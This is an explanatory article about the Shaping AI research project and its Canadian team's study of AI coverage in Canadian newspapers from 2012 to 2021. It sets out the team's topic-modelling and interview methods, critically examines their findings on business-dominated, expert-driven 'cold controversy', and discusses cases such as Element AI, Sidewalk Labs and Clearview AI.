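# Fenwick McKelvey and the Shaping AI project on AI controversies in Canadian media

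## What is the Shaping AI project, and what is McKelvey's part in it?

Shaping AI is a social science project on how artificial intelligence became a public matter and how disputes about it open and close. Teams in Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Canada ran it from February 2021 to January 2024 under the full title *Shaping 21st Century AI: Controversies and Closure in Media, Policy, and Research*. They studied the years 2012 to 2021, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) moved from university laboratories into national economic plans. The Canadian team found that the country's newspapers covered this change mostly as business news and drew much of their expertise from the scientists who build the technology.

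Two Montreal academics lead that team. Fenwick McKelvey is an associate professor of communication studies at Concordia University who works on information and communication technology policy. His book *Internet Daemons* (2018) is about the software that manages internet traffic. Jonathan Roberge is a sociologist of digital culture and a professor at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), a graduate research university in Quebec. His edited books include *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2020). Roberge is the grant's principal investigator and McKelvey is the co-investigator. Both co-wrote all four of the team's main publications, three of which list a doctoral or postdoctoral researcher before them.

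*Entraîner l'actualité* (Dandurand, Blottière et al., 2023), the French edition of the team's study of the press, lists the leaders of the other three teams. Christian Katzenbach leads the German team, at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin and the University of Bremen. Noortje Marres leads the British team at the University of Warwick, with Michael Castelle as co-investigator, and Donato Ricci leads the French team at the médialab of Sciences Po in Paris. Katzenbach also leads the international project, according to the University of Warwick's *Shaping 21st Century AI* page.

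The project's funding came from the Open Research Area, a competition through which the research councils of the four countries jointly fund social science. The Berlin institute's project page, HIIG's *Shaping 21st Century AI*, gives the grant as €1.7 million. INRS's *Une importante subvention de recherche en sociologie de l'intelligence artificielle* (2020) reports a total of just over C$2.4 million, of which Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council paid nearly C$370,000, or about 15 per cent.

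Each team studied its own country in four areas: public policy, scientific research, the media and public engagement. According to HIIG's description of the plan, the teams would map policy initiatives, white papers and regulations. To study research, they would examine publication archives and attend workshops and conferences. The media work would cover niche websites and social media as well as major news outlets. The teams created the public engagement themselves, through workshops where members of the public and stakeholders could debate how the technology should develop.

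The grid allows researchers to compare policy with science within one country, or French media with Canadian media. All four countries wanted to lead in AI, but Dandurand and colleagues expected their differences to matter. Britain had a strong financial technology sector and DeepMind, Germany was trying to build an AI industry while keeping strict data protection, and President Macron was promoting "AI for humanity" in France. Canada had two of the founders of deep learning and a government willing to fund them heavily.

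### Controversy, closure and cold controversy

Sociologists of science value disputes because the people involved have to state what they otherwise take for granted, such as who counts as an expert or who stands to gain. Most of that is hard to see once the dispute is over. Dandurand and colleagues follow the sociologist Tommaso Venturini, who defines a controversy as any piece of science or technology that nobody has yet stabilised. His shorthand is "shared uncertainty", which may be about the facts, the interests at stake, or whether the technology is worth having.

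Early work in this tradition examined disputes over who deserved credit for a discovery. Later researchers looked at the harm that technologies did to particular groups and, from the 1970s, at how scientists settle disputes among themselves. More recently, they have studied disputes in courts and bureaucracies, and the Canadian team treats newspapers as another place to study them.

Closure is the point at which people stop treating a dispute as open, whether or not anyone has resolved it. It can come from evidence, a funding programme, an official declaration, or an editor's decision that a story is over. The four teams began with the hypothesis that AI's introduction into society includes real episodes of dissent, which tend to die down through some mechanism of closure.

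Dandurand and colleagues open their study with a dispute within computer science. Proponents of symbolic AI tried to write human reasoning into machines as explicit rules and representations, while connectionists built networks loosely modelled on neurons that learned by adjusting statistical weights. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early connectionist machine in the late 1950s. By the mid-1960s connectionist work had stalled, while symbolic AI gained attention and funding, some of it from the American military's research agency. Decades later, deep learning, the descendant of Rosenblatt's machine, took over both the field and the name "AI".

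On 14 March 2022, the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote on Twitter that the argument was still going on and probably would be in thirty years. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied the next day that he had never called his own work AI, and that the public and the media had started doing so around 2013. Dandurand and colleagues think LeCun gives the press too much of the responsibility, since journalists shaped the idea of AI together with the people they interviewed. Still, readers who see AI presented as a single thing have little reason to suspect that researchers disagree about what it is.

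Some members of the symbolic school have not conceded, so the question is still open and newspapers have reason to cover it. The dispute fits the team's idea of a cold controversy, which is a matter that researchers or policymakers dispute but that the coverage does not present as disputed. The term comes from *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), an article named after the processes that, in their account, cool debate over a technology's merits.

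A cold controversy and a settled question look the same in a newspaper. Telling them apart requires evidence of disagreement from other sources, which is a good reason to study research and policy alongside the media. The researchers also have to decide how much disagreement among specialists a general newspaper ought to reflect.

### The Canadian setting

Canada is a promising place to look for cold controversies because many of its institutions had reason to want AI to succeed. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues, in *Sciences et dissonances* (2024), trace this interest to the early 1980s, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity with federal and provincial funding, chose AI as a research priority. It offered Geoffrey Hinton a post at the University of Toronto and kept supporting neural networks when few others would. In 2012 Hinton's group won ImageNet,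 a contest in which programs identify what is in photographs, by such a large margin that much of the field changed methods. Google bought Hinton's start-up the following year.

CIFAR also presents this history as a story of foresight. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues compare that account with the view of Robert Hunt and Théo Lepage-Richer, who have written on the institute's history. They see CIFAR's larger contribution as a way of organising science, in networks that tie universities to companies and governments around priorities chosen in advance. They add that this arrangement kept those priorities away from public scrutiny.

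In 2017 the federal government launched its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy with C$125 million. According to the University of Toronto (2022), this made Canada the first country to implement a national AI strategy. The strategy supported three institutes: Vector in Toronto, centred on Hinton; Mila in Montreal, centred on the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio; and Amii in Edmonton, centred on Richard Sutton. Quebec added C$475 million between 2017 and 2020.

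The same people hold many roles in this system. When Chartier-Edwards and colleagues were writing, Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal, scientific director of both Mila and the data institute IVADO, co-director of a CIFAR programme, a consultant to the software company ServiceNow, and co-chair of the council that advises the federal government on AI. Although this is not improper in itself, a reporter who called Bengio for an explanation of deep learning was also talking to someone involved in policy and business, which readers would not necessarily know.

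### What the Canadian team published

The team began with the press. *Training the News* (Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, 2022) examined ten years of coverage through interviews with 14 journalists and a computer analysis of 7,244 articles from five publications. INRS posted the English text in December 2022. The French edition, which the team produced with the translation program DeepL and then corrected, followed in 2023. Postdoctoral researcher Guillaume Dandurand is the first of the study's eight authors. McKelvey is also an author, and the credits give him and Roberge joint "intellectual direction".

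One of the eight, Blottière (2023), also used the interviews in a master's thesis on how journalists' work and the organisation of the AI community affect each other. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge used the press material to make a theoretical argument in *Freezing out*, published in *Big Data & Society* in December 2023. Human-IST (2025), a research institute in Fribourg, lists the paper in a special issue with others from the British and French teams.

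McKelvey had a larger role in the policy report, *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams: AI Governance in Canada (2011–2022)*, published in April 2024. McKelvey and Sophie Toupin coordinated the research and edited the volume with Roberge. *New Report* (McKelvey, 2024), an announcement to fellow communication scholars, lists four main findings. First, Canadian governments have treated AI chiefly as economic and industrial policy, and the country's symbolic investment in the technology dampens critical discussion of its risks. Second, governance is uncoordinated and lacks clear mandates to consult the public or good ways to take in public input. Third, policy largely omits Indigenous rights and data sovereignty, the creative and cultural sectors, and the environment. Fourth, the federal government is itself a major developer and user of AI, which legislation has done little to address.

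The first of these is similar to the argument about newspapers, in that national pride helps cool controversy in policy as routine reporting does in the press. But the evidence is different, because the policy volume consists of case studies, including ones on the government's algorithmic impact assessments, its buying of AI systems, its consultations on facial recognition, and CIFAR.

The last finding was relevant to a bill that Parliament was then debating, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It was Canada's first attempt at a general AI law, and the draft did not cover the government's own systems. In an article that Western News republished, McKelvey and Joanna Redden of Western University called for Parliament to split the act from the larger bill that contained it and send it back for public consultation. They cited a register, compiled by Redden's group, of 303 AI applications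 in Canadian government agencies, whereas the government had published only 18 of the impact assessments that its own rules required. They also noted that four per cent of the C$2.4 billion in new AI spending announced that month was for social impacts. The act failed to pass before the 2025 election, according to a policy observatory at the University of Essex.

For the research report *Sciences et dissonances*, the team interviewed 19 specialists at Canadian institutions in the summer of 2023. Each interview lasted between one and three hours. Just under two thirds of the specialists came from science and engineering, and the sample also included social scientists. Nicolas Chartier-Edwards, a doctoral student at INRS, is the first of the report's six authors, and McKelvey and Roberge are the last two.

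Its main result is a wide gap between the story of national leadership in AI that Canadian state and media institutions promote and the situation of AI researchers. The researchers described a struggle for money, data and computing power in a field that large American companies dominate. They did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" means. Some disputed that making models bigger is the main way to make progress, and thought that focusing on size would harm their discipline in the long run. Many doubted the talk of existential risk and wanted more done about harms that researchers have already documented. Disinformation was one of the few worries they shared, at least on the surface.

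Chartier-Edwards and colleagues were surprised by how little these views varied by discipline. Computer scientists and social scientists often raised the same concerns, and the team describes their positions as a continuum. This suggests that some of the objections to AI come from people who build it.

The interviews are the right kind of evidence for a cold controversy because they show people who know the technology disagreeing about it. But the team acknowledges that the sample may be skewed. They invited 89 specialists, and surprisingly few from Mila and the Vector Institute replied. They suspect that those who gave up an hour or more were already worried or dissatisfied, while colleagues who benefit from the existing funding were less willing to talk. The interviews also took place after the release of ChatGPT, about two years after the newspaper sample ends. They show that Canadian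 researchers disagreed in 2023, but are weaker evidence of how much disagreement a reporter could have found in 2017.

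## What did the team find in Canadian news coverage, and how?

Dandurand and colleagues had hoped to study 13 news outlets from across Canada with different politics and readers, but most of the archives were too expensive to obtain for computer analysis. They collected 7,244 articles from 2012 to 2021 from the five publications they could acquire.

| Publication | Language | Articles | Share of total |
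|---|---|---|---|
| *The Globe and Mail* | English | 2,788 | 38.5% |
| *La Presse* | French | 2,295 | 31.7% |
| *Le Devoir* | French | 1,152 | 15.9% |
| *Toronto Star* | English | 954 | 13.2% |
| *Maclean's* | English | 55 | 0.8% |

All five have their headquarters in Toronto or Montreal, the home cities of the Vector Institute and Mila. The *Globe and Mail*, which has a large business section, supplied almost three quarters of the English articles, so the findings about the English-language press largely reflect that newspaper's coverage.

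The team searched for "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "ML", "deep learning" and any word beginning with "algorithm", and for the French equivalents. The search was broad enough to pick up articles about iA Financial Group, an insurance company whose name matches the French abbreviation "IA", and video-game reviews that use "AI" for the simple routines that control a game's characters. Dandurand and colleagues kept these articles because they considered them part of the wider picture of AI in the press, which is reasonable for the game reviews but hard to defend for the articles about the insurer.

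### Sorting the articles and finding the names

The researchers used topic modelling to find out what the articles were about. They first tried three standard methods (latent Dirichlet allocation, non-negative matrix factorisation and latent semantic analysis), which reduce each article to a tally of its words and require the researcher to choose the number of topics in advance. The results were unbalanced, and some topics seemed meaningless.

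They then used Top2Vec, a program that Dimo Angelov published in 2020. Top2Vec places every article and word in the same mathematical space, so that articles with similar wording are close together and close to the words typical of them. It then finds clusters of articles and treats each cluster as a topic, described by the words nearest its centre. Top2Vec therefore determines the number of topics from the data.

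The team ran the program, Top2Vec, separately on each language and got 39 topics in French and 55 in English. Top2Vec groups similar articles, but people have to interpret the resulting topics, so the researchers read the articles closest to each one and sorted the topics into six larger groups, including "political economy."

To count people and organisations, the team used named-entity recognition from spaCy, a free software library. Its models, trained on texts in which people marked the names by hand, use context to predict whether "Ford", for example, is the premier of Ontario or the car maker. The team then merged variants of the same name, so that "Bengio" and "M. Bengio" both count as Yoshua Bengio. The resulting tally does not distinguish people whom reporters interviewed from those mentioned in passing.

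### The journalists

The team also listed about 60 people who had reported on AI and interviewed 14 of them by video between June and September 2021. The interviews lasted one to two hours and followed 19 questions about the journalists' careers, their newsrooms, points of dispute and agreement over AI, and the people and institutions involved.

Seven of the 14 journalists worked in English and seven in French. Six were on staff at established news organisations, six were freelancers and two had moved to universities. Nine lived in Quebec, four in Ontario and one in British Columbia. Only one was a woman and only one was not white, which the researchers say matches the make-up of the AI beat. Most covered business or technology, while two specialised in politics and one in the arts. This matters for the main finding because business and technology reporters are the most likely to have come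 across AI as a business story.

### How much of it was business news?

Dandurand and colleagues write in their summary that nearly 45 per cent of French coverage ran in the business pages, but in the body of the study they count 1,108 of 3,318 articles, or 33.4 per cent. They also give the count for *Le Devoir*, and subtracting it from the total leaves the figures for *La Presse*.

| | In business sections | All AI articles | Share |
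|---|---|---|---|
| *Le Devoir* | 252 | 1,118 | 22.5% |
| *La Presse* (by subtraction) | 856 | 2,200 | 38.9% |
| Both | 1,108 | 3,318 | 33.4% |

Neither newspaper reaches 45 per cent, so no combination of the two could. A 45 per cent share would take about 1,493 business articles, 385 more than the team counted. The total of 3,318 is also 129 short of the 3,447 French articles in the corpus, but even if all 129 had run in the business pages, the share would be only 35.9 per cent.

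The text refers to nine annexes, but the published French edition ends with its bibliography and does not include them. Judging by how the text cites them, they list names and topics, and none seems to deal with newspaper sections.

The discrepancy may come from whether technology articles are counted as business. *La Presse* files its technology pages under business on its website. One interviewee recalled that the paper had launched a separate technology section, failed to attract advertisers and moved the reporting back into the business pages a few months later. Counting technology articles as business would raise the business share, but the study does not give the numbers needed to check whether it would reach 45 per cent. The lower figure is preferable because it comes with the underlying counts.

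A third is still a lot for one section, and the team reports that business pages carried more AI articles than technology pages or any other section. At *Le Devoir*, technology and science had 154 articles, or 13.8 per cent. But 712 articles, nearly two thirds of the paper's total, ran outside both business and technology and science. It is also hard to know how unusual a third is without knowing what share of all articles in these newspapers run in the business pages. The false matches for the insurer iA probably push the figure up, since stories about an insurer tend to be business stories.

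The section count covers only the French papers, because the service that supplied the English articles did not record which section each one ran in. The evidence for the English coverage comes from the topics.

### What the topics add

Across both languages, Dandurand and colleagues found 2,526 articles on business, the economy and funding (about 35 per cent of the corpus) and 2,010 on applications of AI in areas such as health care, transport, shopping and farming (about 28 per cent). Some of the most prominent topics in both languages were investment and finance, the trade war over the Chinese company Huawei, and the replacement of workers by robots.

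Two different measures both put business at around a third, which is reassuring. But the topic totals depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the topics. At one point they describe retail and self-driving cars as economic subjects, but the final grouping puts retail under applications and self-driving cars under ethics. The study calls business the dominant theme in some places and applications in others, because applications lead by 31 to 27 when topics are counted instead of articles.

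Of the remaining topics, 14 were about arts and popular culture, ten were about ethics and social debates, and 13 had nothing to do with AI. The groups add up to 96 topics although the program found 94, probably because a few topics belong to more than one group. Eleven of the 13 were in English, a fifth of all the English topics. One consisted of common French words such as "le" and "une", perhaps because "ai" is a form of the French verb "to have" and so matched the search for "AI". The researchers left the irrelevant topics out of their analysis.

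The last topic, which was a surprise, consisted of *Toronto Star* reports on junior hockey games in Quebec that a program called Wordsmith had written from match statistics. Each report ended with a note saying so, and the wording of that note is probably why the reports were grouped together. The team found almost no discussion of tools like Wordsmith in the coverage, and most of the journalists did not mention them either.

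Dandurand and colleagues conclude that English and French coverage did not differ significantly. The mix of topics was similar. French coverage had 12 topics on business, 13 on applications and five on ethics, while English coverage had 15, 18 and five. The clearest difference was in coverage of local figures, with Hinton appearing more often in the English papers and Bengio in the French ones. But the team reports no statistical test. It also lacked section data for English, so it could not compare the two languages on the measure that best supports its claim about business news.

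### When the coverage grew

Most of the journalists said the excitement began in 2014 or 2015, but the main increase in the monthly counts came later. Coverage in both languages rose sharply from just before 2017, the year of the federal AI strategy, until 2020, when it levelled off.

The researchers describe this as a hype cycle, in which expectations climb, meet disappointment and then settle at a more realistic level. Drawing on the interviews, they divide the decade into three phases. Until 2016, reporters mostly explained what AI was and what it might do. From 2017 they also covered disputes, such as those over the sensor-filled district that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned for Toronto's waterfront, and over Canadian police using facial recognition from the American company Clearview AI. By the end of the period, journalists treated AI as an ordinary part of life and routinely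 covered its ethics.

The counts support the timing, but they measure only how much the newspapers published, and a plateau in the number of articles doesn't show disappointment. Researchers have drawn different conclusions about that from the same 14 interviews. Blottiere (2022), in *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées*, concludes that the lack of concrete results soon shifted coverage towards AI's failures. Dandurand and colleagues think failures rarely made the news. Their main exception is Element AI, a Montreal start-up that Bengio co-founded in 2016 and that was sold to the American company ServiceNow in 2020, and even then they found the criticism modest. A yearly count of critical articles would settle the disagreement.

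### Was the coverage enthusiastic?

The team's first main finding is that technology news tends to be optimistic. One French-speaking journalist estimated that the media present new technology in a "wow" way 90 per cent of the time. This was an impression of technology reporting in general, not a measurement of articles about AI. Many of the other interviewees agreed, though some thought the coverage fairly balanced. The team did not score the 7,244 articles for tone, so the finding is based on the interviews with journalists and the researchers' reading of selected articles.

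When asked in interviews about controversies over AI, reporters most often named privacy, self-driving cars, bias and surveillance by facial recognition. They mentioned weapons, faked videos, jobs and power less often, and climate change and elections even less often. When the researchers asked what was not in dispute, reporters gave three answers: AI is beneficial, especially in health care; it is here to stay; and it raises problems of ethics and privacy.

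The newspapers covered arguments about AI, and the journalists could list them. Most were about how to use the technology, and very few were about whether Canada needed it, or needed so much of it. One interviewee spoke of a general acceptance that AI research and deployment would continue. The team uses "cold controversy" to mean something closer to this pattern than to a simple lack of criticism.

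### Who appears in the articles

The clearest numbers in the study are the counts of names.

| Name | Role | Mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning researcher, Montreal | 491 | 344 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning researcher, Toronto | 190 | 117 |
| Stephen Hawking | Physicist | 71 | 63 |
| Jean-François Gagné | Co-founder of Element AI | 65 | 32 |
| Joëlle Pineau | Researcher at McGill University and Facebook | 48 | 30 |
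| Yann LeCun | Deep learning researcher, Facebook | 24 | 15 |
| Yves Gingras | Historian and sociologist of science, Montreal | 8 | 7 |

Only politicians such as Justin Trudeau and Donald Trump, and technology executives such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often than the leading AI scientists. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, an article for general readers, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) identify Hawking as the most-cited critical voice and note the absence of social scientists. Gingras, an outspoken critic of the Canadian enthusiasm for AI, was mentioned eight times in ten years, compared with 79 times for the Terminator.

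The imbalance is real but narrower than it first looks, since Bengio appears in only 344 articles, or 4.7 per cent of the corpus. Dandurand and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Roberge, Kevin Morin and Marius Senneville, which found Bengio in 93 per cent of *La Presse*'s articles on AI. Even if all 344 articles had appeared in *La Presse*, they would make up only 15 per cent of its 2,295, so the earlier study must have used a much narrower selection, perhaps articles mainly about AI. If so, the later study's broad search understates Bengio's prominence in stories about AI research.

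The team also reports that no critical AI researcher appeared more than 40 times. That threshold is high, since even LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not reach it. Coverage favoured computer scientists over critics, and Bengio and Hinton most of all.

Counting names also doesn't show what each person said. The analysis classes Bengio as a promoter of AI, but he has also campaigned against autonomous weapons, and an article quoting that warning would add to the same total as one announcing a new laboratory. Hawking, the newspapers' leading critic of AI, was mentioned 71 times in 63 articles, barely more than once each, which suggests that many were passing references. The team's explanation of how debate cools includes reporters' reasons for returning to the same experts, such as deadlines and the difficulty of the subject.

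### Public money

Dandurand and colleagues found little scrutiny of the public funding behind Canadian AI, or of the close ties between the universities, companies and governments that benefit from it. None of the 14 journalists they interviewed raised these ties as a controversy when asked which disputes the press had covered well or badly. Scale AI, a Montreal consortium that managed more than C$280 million in federal investment in 2020–21, came up only occasionally. One reporter described its work as rather obscure and said the press usually covers the companies that receive money, not the bodies that distribute it.

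The newspapers did report on the funding itself. In 2018, the federal government committed almost C$1 billion to five industry networks called "superclusters", including Scale AI. The team found several articles that repeated the same quotation from the innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, who compared the plan to Silicon Valley. Objections appeared mainly in opinion pieces. In the *Globe and Mail* in 2020, the columnist Konrad Yakabuski argued that a billion dollars could not transform a two-trillion-dollar economy and that the government had no adequate way to measure the results.

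This finding depends more on the interviews and close reading than on the computer analysis. Top2Vec groups articles by their wording, and an article attacking the superclusters uses much the same words as one announcing them. Yakabuski's column and the reports quoting Bains could easily be grouped together as articles about funding.

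## How does a disputed technology come to look undisputed?

Dandurand and colleagues attribute the coverage to the way newspapers work, and in their account nobody has to suppress a story. Reporters with little time write what they think readers want and call the scientists they already know. Those scientists have reasons to be hopeful about AI, and newspapers print their hopes as facts. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge called this process "freezing out" in their 2023 article of that name, but the steps described here come from the team's longer study of the press.

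### Money, space and the business pages

The team's explanation starts with advertising. It cites figures from the media scholar Dwayne Winseck that Canadian newspapers' revenue fell from C$4.9 billion in 2008 to C$1.9 billion in 2020, while the number of full-time journalists dropped from 13,500 to 10,500. Facebook, Google and Amazon were taking 90 per cent of online advertising.

A newspaper in that position has little reason to keep a technology desk, and without one, technology stories tend to go to the business editors. One reporter's first assignments were reviews of phones and tablets for gift guides, which ran in the business section. Another pointed out that most Canadian technology companies sell to other companies, so general readers never use their products and the news is about who raised money and who runs the firm. If so, some of the business coverage reflects the industry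 and would continue even in a well-funded newsroom.

The team did not test the effect of advertising directly. One test would be to compare the newspapers with CBC/Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, which received nearly C$1.4 billion in federal money in 2020–21 and earned about C$250 million from advertising. If its coverage was just as focused on business, lost advertising would explain less of the newspapers' focus on business.

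Most of the journalists said they chose their own angles after informal conversations with editors, guided by what they thought would interest the public. This favours gadgets, cars and jobs over subjects such as the state's use of facial recognition. One freelancer pointed out that ordinary hockey fans happily argue about advanced statistics, and wanted technology coverage to reach that level by going into detail and making it interesting. But building such an audience takes time, and newsrooms that are losing money need stories that attract people immediately.

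A journalist with more than twenty years' experience said that reporters who choose their own angles still don't produce varied coverage, because they are much alike and learn to recognise the same things as news. Technology reporters also tend to like technology, which is often why they cover it, and one interviewee described them as its apostles.

### Why reporters defer to the people who build AI

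The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use "contributory expertise" to mean the skill to advance a field, which a computer scientist who designs neural networks has. Someone with "interactional expertise" can't do that work but knows the language well enough to discuss it with those who can. Reporters need interactional expertise to tell when a scientist is overreaching. Without it, they may simply pass on what they hear.

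Technical knowledge of AI is hard to acquire. One journalist remembered being the only reporter at lectures that Bengio gave at the Université de Montréal. The students were thrilled when Bengio zoomed in on the pixels of an image to show how a computer tells a dog's hair from a meaningless dot, but the reporter found it far too technical for the public. Another interviewee thought that even a journalist who was very good at mathematics would struggle to challenge Bengio. Newspapers also limit how much detail a reporter can use. "There's only room for so much depth about technical issues," one reporter told Dandurand and colleagues.

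Lack of time is as much of a problem as difficulty. A freelancer said that a 1,000-word column would take two days and pay C$200. With an article due the next day, a reporter calls people who answer the phone. They are usually existing contacts, and the reporter often knows what they will say. The freelancer admitted that relying on them was partly laziness, and added that reporters would call an AI ethicist for an article about ethics but not for one about a new mapping app.

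These habits matter because the people on the contact list have a stake in the subject. Sociologists of science call it *translation* when people restate an issue so that others come to share their view of it. Canadian deep learning researchers did this when they presented their techniques as an economic force that could change the country. Ministers, investors and business editors with no particular interest in neural networks could then see a reason to care. The sociologist Michel Callon calls someone in the researchers' position an "obligatory passage point" because anyone who wants to discuss the technology has to go through them.

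Others also accept such a person as a spokesperson for the technology and the institutions behind it. At the time of the study, Hinton advised both the Vector Institute and Google. Hinton, Pineau and Bengio had all held advisory or decision-making posts at CIFAR, which distributed federal research money to laboratories including their own. One journalist had noticed that companies, officials and academics now all said the same thing, and saw this as progress because they had hardly talked to one another before.

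Dandurand and colleagues also object that scientists use their fame to speak on matters outside their field. Their example is Bengio's 2020 media tour for a COVID-19 app that Mila had developed. In an interview with the *Montreal Gazette*, Bengio discussed public trust, political leadership and staffing for contact tracing, all of which fall outside computer science. The example is weaker than they suggest, because Bengio led the institute behind the app and a reporter had good reason to ask him. He was also pessimistic about the chances that Quebec would adopt it. Still, a public health specialist with no app to promote could have answered the same questions.

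### When promises become news

These spokespeople often talk about the future. Sociologists use the term *technological expectations* for claims about what a technology will do that attract money, attention and policy before the technology can do it. If enough investors believe that AI will transform industry, they will fund start-ups and laboratories, whatever the technology can do at the time. The team accepts that people will make forecasts but criticizes newspapers for reporting them as if they had already come true or soon would. In 2016, for example, a journalist in *Le Devoir* described robots that would replace humans by 2020.

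The most revealing interview is about an article that a reporter held back. From about 2016, companies were telling journalists that AI could perform small miracles in industry. One newsroom assigned three reporters to find working examples in Quebec. They found only trivial ones and realised that the companies had been fooling them for two years. One small firm claimed to have spent a year training a deep learning system to run its production line, and said it would switch the system on any day now. When the reporter visited, the system wasn't ready. The reporter wrote the article but set it aside, then called the firm again in 2021 and learned that the system still wasn't running. The article appeared after the team's interview, with the failures in its last section.

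Blottiere quotes another interviewee who knew what counted as AI and what did not, but used the term loosely because novelty works in the media. Both interviewees knew enough to be sceptical in print, but their sense of what makes a story held them back. This supports the team's view that routine news judgement can cool a debate. It also suggests that technical training for journalists would not be enough.

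Expectations can also persist after bad news. In 2022, just after the newspaper sample ends, *La Presse* reported that only 6 per cent of Quebec businesses used AI. Its columnist Jean-Philippe Décarie took this to mean that firms were missing an opportunity, while the team took it as a sign that deep learning is hard to put to use. The figure alone is consistent with both interpretations. A few weeks later, the press reported a study, commissioned by Forum IA Québec, that ranked Quebec among the world's leaders in AI. The provincial government had created the forum to promote the technology. Mahdi Khelfaoui, a specialist in measuring scientific output, replied in an opinion piece that the study's indicators were invalid or absurd.

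### Element AI

For example, newspapers presented Element AI, Bengio's start-up, as a rival to Google and Facebook and a pioneer of a new industrial revolution. One of the team's interviewees said several journalists knew it had no working product or service, despite its public statements and the millions it had raised.

ServiceNow's purchase of the company became public in November 2020. The *Globe and Mail* later reported a price of $230 million and said that the founders had lost most of the value of their holdings. According to Dandurand and colleagues, the local press only then turned critical, and only modestly. The headline of a *La Presse* editorial translates as "At least they tried".

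The claim about what journalists knew comes from one person interviewed in 2021, when the outcome was known and it was easy to remember having had doubts. Some earlier coverage was also skeptical. In July 2019, a *Globe* headline called the company's plan a "high-stakes gamble". But if the interviewee is right, reporters knew the essential fact well before they used it. A product's failure to appear, unlike a takeover, doesn't give business reporters something to write about on a particular day.

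### Three disputes and how they ended

The dispute over Sidewalk Labs was much livelier. In 2017, the company, a sister of Google, won a tender to develop 12 acres of former industrial land on Toronto's waterfront. It promised crossings that would detect disabled pedestrians and give them more time, and software that would heat buildings only when necessary. At the announcement, Justin Trudeau said that he and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had been discussing a collaboration for a few years. The remark made it sound as if the tender had been fixed, and Trudeau soon retracted it. Critics also asked what the company would do with data about people who lived in or near the district.

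Sidewalk Labs tried to calm the argument by hiring Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert known for the principle of building privacy into a system's design. This helped until the company developed software that used phone data to map people's commutes. It then proposed an independent trust to manage anonymised "urban data", but this increased distrust. Cavoukian and others resigned, and opponents organised under the name #BlockSidewalk. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three levels of government, and Ontario's new provincial government restructured the waterfront agency. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020, as the pandemic began.

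Clearview AI's Canadian business collapsed more quickly. The American company had built its facial recognition tool with data it took from social media without people's consent. Its Canadian clients included the federal police, nearly twenty police services across the country, the Department of National Defence and the railway company Via Rail. One journalist thought the secrecy of government use finally started a public debate, and several called for stronger laws. Clearview voluntarily left the Canadian market during an investigation by the federal privacy commissioner. In the team's view, the scandal only briefly interrupted the praise for a "fourth industrial revolution", and the legislation journalists had called for was slow to arrive.

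The Montreal Declaration on responsible AI cooled debate by building agreement. It sets out ten principles, including privacy, equity and prudence, that companies, governments and research institutions can choose to follow. During the two-year consultation, newspapers covered serious questions about bias and how far machines should take part in decisions. *La Presse* interviewed an ethicist from the project about job losses and the power of large technology companies. But by 2018, when the organisers adopted the text, most articles were about the process and its possible effects, and journalists rarely asked why the rules should be voluntary. Dandurand and colleagues point out that nobody promotes irresponsible AI, so the Declaration gave people little to disagree with. They also criticise the organisers for leaving out social scientists who took a more combative view.

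### "Ethics" as the accepted criticism

The team sees the Declaration as part of a wider change in which "ethics" became the accepted way to criticise AI. Companies and laboratories could talk about ethics without accepting any legal obligation. Discrimination and other problems then looked like things developers could fix themselves by following good principles. In their article for general readers, Dandurand and colleagues call the principles behind responsible AI "vague, voluntary and toothless".

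Coverage of self-driving cars had a similar weakness. Newspapers offered readers versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to kill one person to save five. Should a car hit a jogger who runs into the road, or swerve and endanger someone else? People debating this puzzle take the cars for granted and consider only how to program them. One journalist complained that these discussions never end. Reporters seldom focused on what carmakers and their shareholders stood to gain from optimistic forecasts.

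The argument works well for the Declaration but less well for the coverage as a whole. The team writes that ethics dominates public discussion of AI, yet few of the topics it found were about ethics, so at most ethics dominated the criticism. Newspapers also published plenty of calls for legislation. The law professor Pierre Trudel repeatedly argued in *Le Devoir* for modern privacy laws, and the team acknowledges that regulation was an important subject in press coverage of surveillance and personal data. It found little argument about the lack of rules for AI as a whole.

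Newspaper articles also cannot show that talk of ethics delayed legislation. Governments may have their own reasons to avoid binding rules, and their reluctance has continued beyond the period the team studied. According to Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It*, the 2026 federal strategy creates no statutory duty to disclose the results of the government's safety investigations and leaves stronger regulation for later.

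### Was there a debate to cool?

Newspapers may have been quiet about AI because there was little to argue about. The team partly concedes this for the early years, noting that critical research on a new technology may not exist yet. A reporter in 2013 would have had fewer critics to call than one in 2019.

By the end of the decade, journalists had plenty of disagreement to report. Gingras was telling them that they had been naive. In 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published evidence that commercial algorithms discriminated by skin colour. In 2020, the parliamentary budget officer could not tell whether the superclusters would speed up innovation, and the businessman Jim Balsillie questioned Canada's industrial strategy for AI. The team's policy report, *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*, also raises the use of racially biased AI in the immigration system.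 The team cites a 2020 review in the medical journal *BMJ* as evidence that people exaggerated AI's benefits even in health care.

To show that newspapers cooled these debates, the team also needs evidence that reporters knew about problems and left them out. The factory story provides it, and Element AI may as well, but that is only two cases in ten years. The journalists who left public funding off their lists of disputes, however, may never have thought of it as one. The team's explanation covers both situations because it does not depend on anyone's intentions, but the remedy does depend on whether the journalist noticed the dispute. Those who didn't need to hear from other people, while those who set the story aside need an editor who thinks failure is news.

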